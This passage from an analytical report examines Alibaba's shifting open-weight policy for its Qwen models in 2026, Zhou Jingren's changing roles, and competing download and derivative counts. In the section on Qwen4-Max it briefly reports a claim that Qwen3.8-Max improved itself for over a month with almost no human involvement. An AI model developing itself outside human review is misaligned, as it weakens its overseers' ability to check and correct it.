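| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open |
| About June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | closed |
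| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | open from 13 August |
| Summer 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | open |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | open |

Alibaba scaled back its open releases in spring 2026. It had offered a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters for download, but the open Qwen3.6 models listed by the newsletter have 27 and 35 billion. Alibaba reversed this in August, when it released the weights of a Max model for the first time. That model, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the April 2025 flagship, but its licence is custom rather than Apache 2.0.

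*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model that had been released with open weights. Alibaba had still not released the Qwen4-Max weights by early December.

### Zhou's changes of post

Alibaba also changed Qwen's leadership several times. On 3 March 2026 Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead and best-known public face, resigned. Recode China AI reports that Alibaba was splitting the team into separate groups for pretraining, post-training, text and other media, which would have reduced Lin's role. Lin reportedly disagreed with this structure. Zhou temporarily took over Qwen while remaining chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

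At a staff meeting after the resignation, Zhou admitted that resources had been tight. He also suggested that he had himself been marginalised inside the company, according to the same newsletter.

On 8 April Alibaba made Zhou chief AI architect for the whole group and head of a new business unit built from Tongyi Lab. Wang (2026) reports in *阿里还需要周靖人吗？* ("Does Alibaba still need Zhou Jingren?") that he gave up the Alibaba Cloud post then. On 8 June he became Alibaba's chief scientist, with the job of setting up an institute for long-term AI research. The same day, Alibaba merged his business unit with another lab to form Token Foundry, a division that Wu runs directly.

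Within days a rumour spread that Zhou was leaving. On 13 June, DoNews' *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职* (2026) repeated a report that he had handed in his resignation. Alibaba denied the rumour and accused people of organising to spread it. Zhou was still chief scientist when he spoke at a conference in Shanghai on 10 September.

He was absent from the main stage at Apsara later that month for the first time in several years, and Liu Dayiheng spoke for Qwen. DoNews' *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (2026) had reported the day before that Liu would lead the project. Liu joined Alibaba in 2021 and had long led Qwen's pretraining. 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) reports that Liu promised Qwen would stay open and said the value of AI should not belong to only a few companies, much as Zhou had argued in January.

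Commentators read all this as a loss of power. Wang asks whether Alibaba had promoted Zhou to a post with less influence, and TrueView's *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), an opinion column, describes his titles growing grander as his control shrinks. The column also offers kinder explanations, such as giving Zhou time for research or making Qwen less dependent on one person. Alibaba described the June appointment as recognition of his work and a strategic decision about the future.

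Zhou no longer runs the team that builds Qwen. How much influence he still has can only be guessed, and he has said almost nothing about it in public. The dates still matter for judging his policy, because Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed while he headed the lab, and the retreat of spring 2026 took place largely while he was running Qwen himself. Alibaba first opened a Max model two months after Wu took over. No source shows who made any of these decisions, so Zhou may have argued for the opposite each time.

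### Revenue, rivals and the reversals

Lin's departure does not fully explain the spring retreat, although the retreat began within weeks of it. Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed while Lin led the team, and it was under pressure to earn money before the resignation. Recode China AI describes Alibaba as losing cloud business to ByteDance and expecting Qwen to bring in customers as well as downloads. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool, and concludes that the company wanted revenue from its best models more than reach.

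Other Chinese companies were making the same move. Hwang reports that the head of Zhipu, a Beijing developer, told investors that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were switching to APIs. He added that Zhipu no longer needed open releases to get noticed abroad. Staff changes at Alibaba can't explain what other companies did, so revenue is the better explanation for Alibaba's move in the spring.

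It fits the August reversal less well. On 16 July Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3, an open model that attracted more attention than any since DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max 18 days later. *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Alibaba claimed a narrow lead over Kimi K3 on key benchmarks. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) attributes the release of the weights to the market share that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had won with cheap open models. Alibaba could have changed its mind about the weights in those 18 days, although it could hardly have trained such a model that quickly.

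Alibaba probably lost few API customers through the release. The weights take up about 4,800 GB, so almost everyone still has to rent the model from a provider. Lv notes that DeepSeek was short of computing power that week and that OpenCode, an overseas open-source project, had warned users of errors. Tsai's argument is strongest in this situation, because a company with a large cloud can serve the demand that a popular open model creates.

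Harry Shum's remark that leaders stay closed and runners-up open up also fits Alibaba's releases if the comparison is only among Chinese companies. Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed when it was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used combination of tests. After Kimi K3 came out, Alibaba opened its next flagship. The remark fits poorly in a worldwide comparison, because Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed even though it generally scored below GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Alibaba's own tests.

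Qwen4-Max is the hardest release to explain by either Shum's remark or the pressure from Moonshot. Stan reports that it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba was still behind on some tests and still had strong reason to compete for developers. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, says the announcement mentioned releasing the weights of smaller models but not those of Max.

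Alibaba was not protecting a secret design either. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already used the same design. Revenue is again the most likely motive. The new model cut the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test from $4.43 to $1.67, and keeping it closed means Alibaba doesn't have to compete with other clouds selling the same model.

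Alibaba is not reported to have given safety as a reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed, although safety would have been an easier reason to defend in public. The company said it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks and had added training against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Alibaba can also switch off a hosted model if these measures fail. At Apsara, Liu had said that Qwen3.8-Max worked on improving itself for more than a month with almost no human involvement, building training data and designing experiments, though Liu called this an early stage. Anyone could already download Qwen3.8-Max.

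Alibaba has begun releasing the smaller Qwen4 models, as promised. Liu said in September that a 27B model would come first, but Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B first, on 4 December under Apache 2.0, according to 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that the model runs in 18 GB of memory and scores higher on the Artificial Analysis index than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters.

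## What the download and derivative counts show

Alibaba's main evidence that open release works is how often people download its models and how many new models they build from them. Both figures have grown very fast.

| Date | Downloads claimed | Derivatives claimed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 300 million | over 100,000 |
| September 2025 | 600 million | about 170,000 |
| January 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 |
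| August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 |

The January figures come from KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models*, which credits them to Hugging Face. Zhou has also claimed that Qwen accounted for over 30% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2024. Qwen is the most downloaded family of open language models in outside counts, but the numbers vary widely between them.

### How the ATOM Report counts

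*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most useful independent count. It covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and leaves out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it.

Their main source is Hugging Face, where any request for a model's files counts as a download. A model's daily count sometimes jumps for no obvious reason, so they removed days that were far outside its usual range, using a cutoff of 2.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the daily counts). But they filtered only the data up to July 2025, and most of Qwen's growth came later.

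To identify derivatives, they rely on a tag in which the uploader names the original model. They count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its tag names one of the models they track. They exclude copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. Some spam still got through and accounts for most of a spike in Qwen's share in June 2024.

Qwen passed Meta's Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million, about 46% of all downloads in the study, against 476.0 million for Llama. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

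### Why the download totals disagree

In September 2025 Alibaba claimed nearly twice as many downloads as Lambert and Brand counted. The gap was larger in the spring, when Lambert and Brand counted 97 million downloads for all Chinese developers by March 2025 and Alibaba claimed 300 million for itself a month later.

Alibaba's totals also include downloads from other sites, such as its own ModelScope, and downloads of its Wan video models. Filtering affects the counts too. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found over 750 million downloads in 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models alone, more than Alibaba had claimed in September for all its releases to date.

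The figure of 3 billion downloads from August 2026 caused more confusion, because Alibaba announced it just as Hugging Face published its own count in *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*. Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) says the downloads came in the past six months. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) repeats this and attributes the figure to Hugging Face. But TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* traces it to a statement that Alibaba emailed to reporters. Hugging Face counted only downloads from its own site in 2026, and reported 2.045 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

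CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint of a China Daily article, gives the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. This is much more likely to be right, because Qwen had passed 1 billion downloads by January, and adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for 2026 gives just over 3 billion. Most of the difference between 3 billion and 2.045 billion, which TNW presents as a sign that Alibaba overstated its lead, probably comes from comparing an all-time total with one for less than eight months.

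Zhou's claim of over 30% is harder to support. By Lambert and Brand's count, all Chinese developers together had 29% of language-model downloads up to March 2025, so Qwen alone probably had less than 30% in 2024. Its share of downloads across all types of model on the site would have been lower still. Zhou may have used raw counts that included the spikes, or a narrower group of models.

### Why the derivative totals disagree

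The August report put the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448, fewer than Alibaba had claimed eleven months earlier. Hugging Face's count passed 170,000 only in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Alibaba probably uses a looser definition of a derivative. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 models when it included every model tagged Qwen. Uploaders might add that tag to a model trained on Qwen's answers rather than built from its weights. The larger count matches Alibaba's claim in January.

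A looser definition may not explain the whole difference. The number of derivatives Alibaba claims grew by about 100,000 between January and August, or almost 500 a day, but the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, found only 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. Uploads to other sites could account for the rest.

Even Hugging Face's stricter count includes many repackaged models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If Hugging Face counted all of these as derivatives, they made up nearly a fifth of the total. The copies help people run Qwen at home, but making them involves no further training.

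### What a download measures

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A software company that tests its product with Qwen3-0.6B 40 times a day, downloading the model afresh each time, would add 14,600 downloads a year, even if nobody read the model's answers. A bank that downloads Qwen3-32B once, installs it on its own servers and gives 20,000 employees access would add one download.

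In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by using internal Hugging Face data that count at most one download per user, per model, per day. The software company would add 365 downloads if all its requests came from one account, and the bank would still add one. They counted 2.2 billion downloads for nearly everything on the site between June 2020 and August 2025, only slightly more than Hugging Face's public count for Qwen alone in under eight months of 2026. Traffic has grown since then, but repeated requests probably account for a large part of the difference.

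Qwen was credited with 4.6% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. This figure understates Qwen's popularity because it credits each download to whoever uploaded the files. The largest share, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models.

Old software inflates the counts too. The AI Wire reports that one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is about three-quarters of the total for all Qwen models.

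Small models gain the most from automated downloads, because they are quick to fetch and take little compute to test with. Qwen has many small models, and six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 32.8 million for OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. By late May the smallest Qwen3 model had 108 million downloads in total, while the original 235B flagship had 4.4 million.

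Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of similar size and age. They call the result the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

A model's score is D divided by C₁₀. D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, b, had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, and the tenth-ranked model of its size had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8.

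Qwen does well on this measure but is not far ahead. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-397B scored 10.1 after 30 days, half the score of Zhipu's GLM-5. In the next size class down, Qwen3.5-122B scored 6.7 after 60 days, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B still scored above 20 after 180 days.

### Whether downloads match use

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps to hosted models, records how many tokens each model processes. This measure is closer to real use than downloads are, and Qwen does much less well on it. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens that open models processed there and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Xiaomi's share came from a single model, released in December, that barely registered in the download counts. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reported in July that the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and named Tencent, Xiaomi,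 DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu among their makers, but not Alibaba.

OpenRouter's data has its own biases. Lambert and Brand had data only for the ten leading open models each month, which undercounts a developer whose users are spread across dozens of model sizes. The data also excludes people who run Qwen on their own machines or directly through Alibaba Cloud. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but found its range of users and models too limited and skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

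In response to doubts about download counts, Lambert and Brand say that all the usage data available to them correlate strongly with the counts and follow the same trends. This is convincing for comparisons between countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones in both downloads and usage. By January 2026, Chinese models had more than 70% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter.

It is less convincing for individual companies, since Qwen had nearly half of all downloads while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in tokens. Lambert and Brand partly explain this difference by model size. Qwen has 44% of downloads for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but DeepSeek has 47% for those above 250 billion, and companies that want the most capable open model have often chosen DeepSeek. The downloads are good evidence that a great many developers use small Qwen models, but not that Qwen does most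 of the work people pay for.

### Has openness built an ecosystem?

Derivatives are better evidence than downloads for Zhou's claim that openness builds an ecosystem, because a derivative usually means that someone chose Qwen and modified it. New derivatives appeared at a steady rate in 2026, which suggests that developers keep returning to Qwen between launches. Hugging Face's August report called Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt. Zhou was right that a large community would form around open models, and developers could not have made these derivatives without access to the weights.

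The counts cover only open models, so openness alone can't explain why Qwen won. Meta and Google also released weights, and several new versions of Google's Gemma did little to raise its share. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face credits Alibaba's regular releases, range of model sizes and use of the Apache 2.0 licence.

Past derivative counts also suggest that developers switch models readily. Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but by February 2026 all European developers combined had 4%. Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Hugging Face's spring report found that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* predicts that Qwen's advantage will take a year or more to undo. That is plausible given the size of the advantage, but Mistral and Llama each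 lost the lead within about two years. TNW reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, which would cut Qwen off from many of its users.

Keeping the top model closed does not seem to have hurt Qwen's download and derivative counts. Downloads nearly tripled between September 2025 and March 2026, while Qwen3-Max was available only as a hosted service, and Qwen's share of new derivatives reached 69%. Most downloads are of small models, so Alibaba can keep the community that uses them while selling its best model separately. The counts are therefore much stronger evidence for releasing a wide range of small models than for releasing the flagship.

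### Downloads and cloud revenue

Zhou's business case depends on people downloading Qwen and then renting computers from Alibaba. None of the download studies tests this. Longpre and colleagues say that downloads do not measure revenue, and Hugging Face's counts leave out API use and private deployments, where Alibaba would earn its money. Rai reports that Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, but does not say how many of them started with a free download.

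Demand for AI computing was rising almost everywhere, so Alibaba's cloud revenue might have grown similarly with closed models. Better evidence of whether the open models increased revenue would be the share of new cloud customers who had already used an open Qwen model, and how much they went on to spend. Alibaba could probably estimate this from its customer records.

The link may also be weak because the most popular Qwen models are small enough to run on a laptop, so the people who download them have little need to rent computing power. Larger models, where DeepSeek has led, are more likely to bring in cloud customers. TNW reports that Alibaba now wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, which would earn it money even from companies that run Qwen on another provider's machines.
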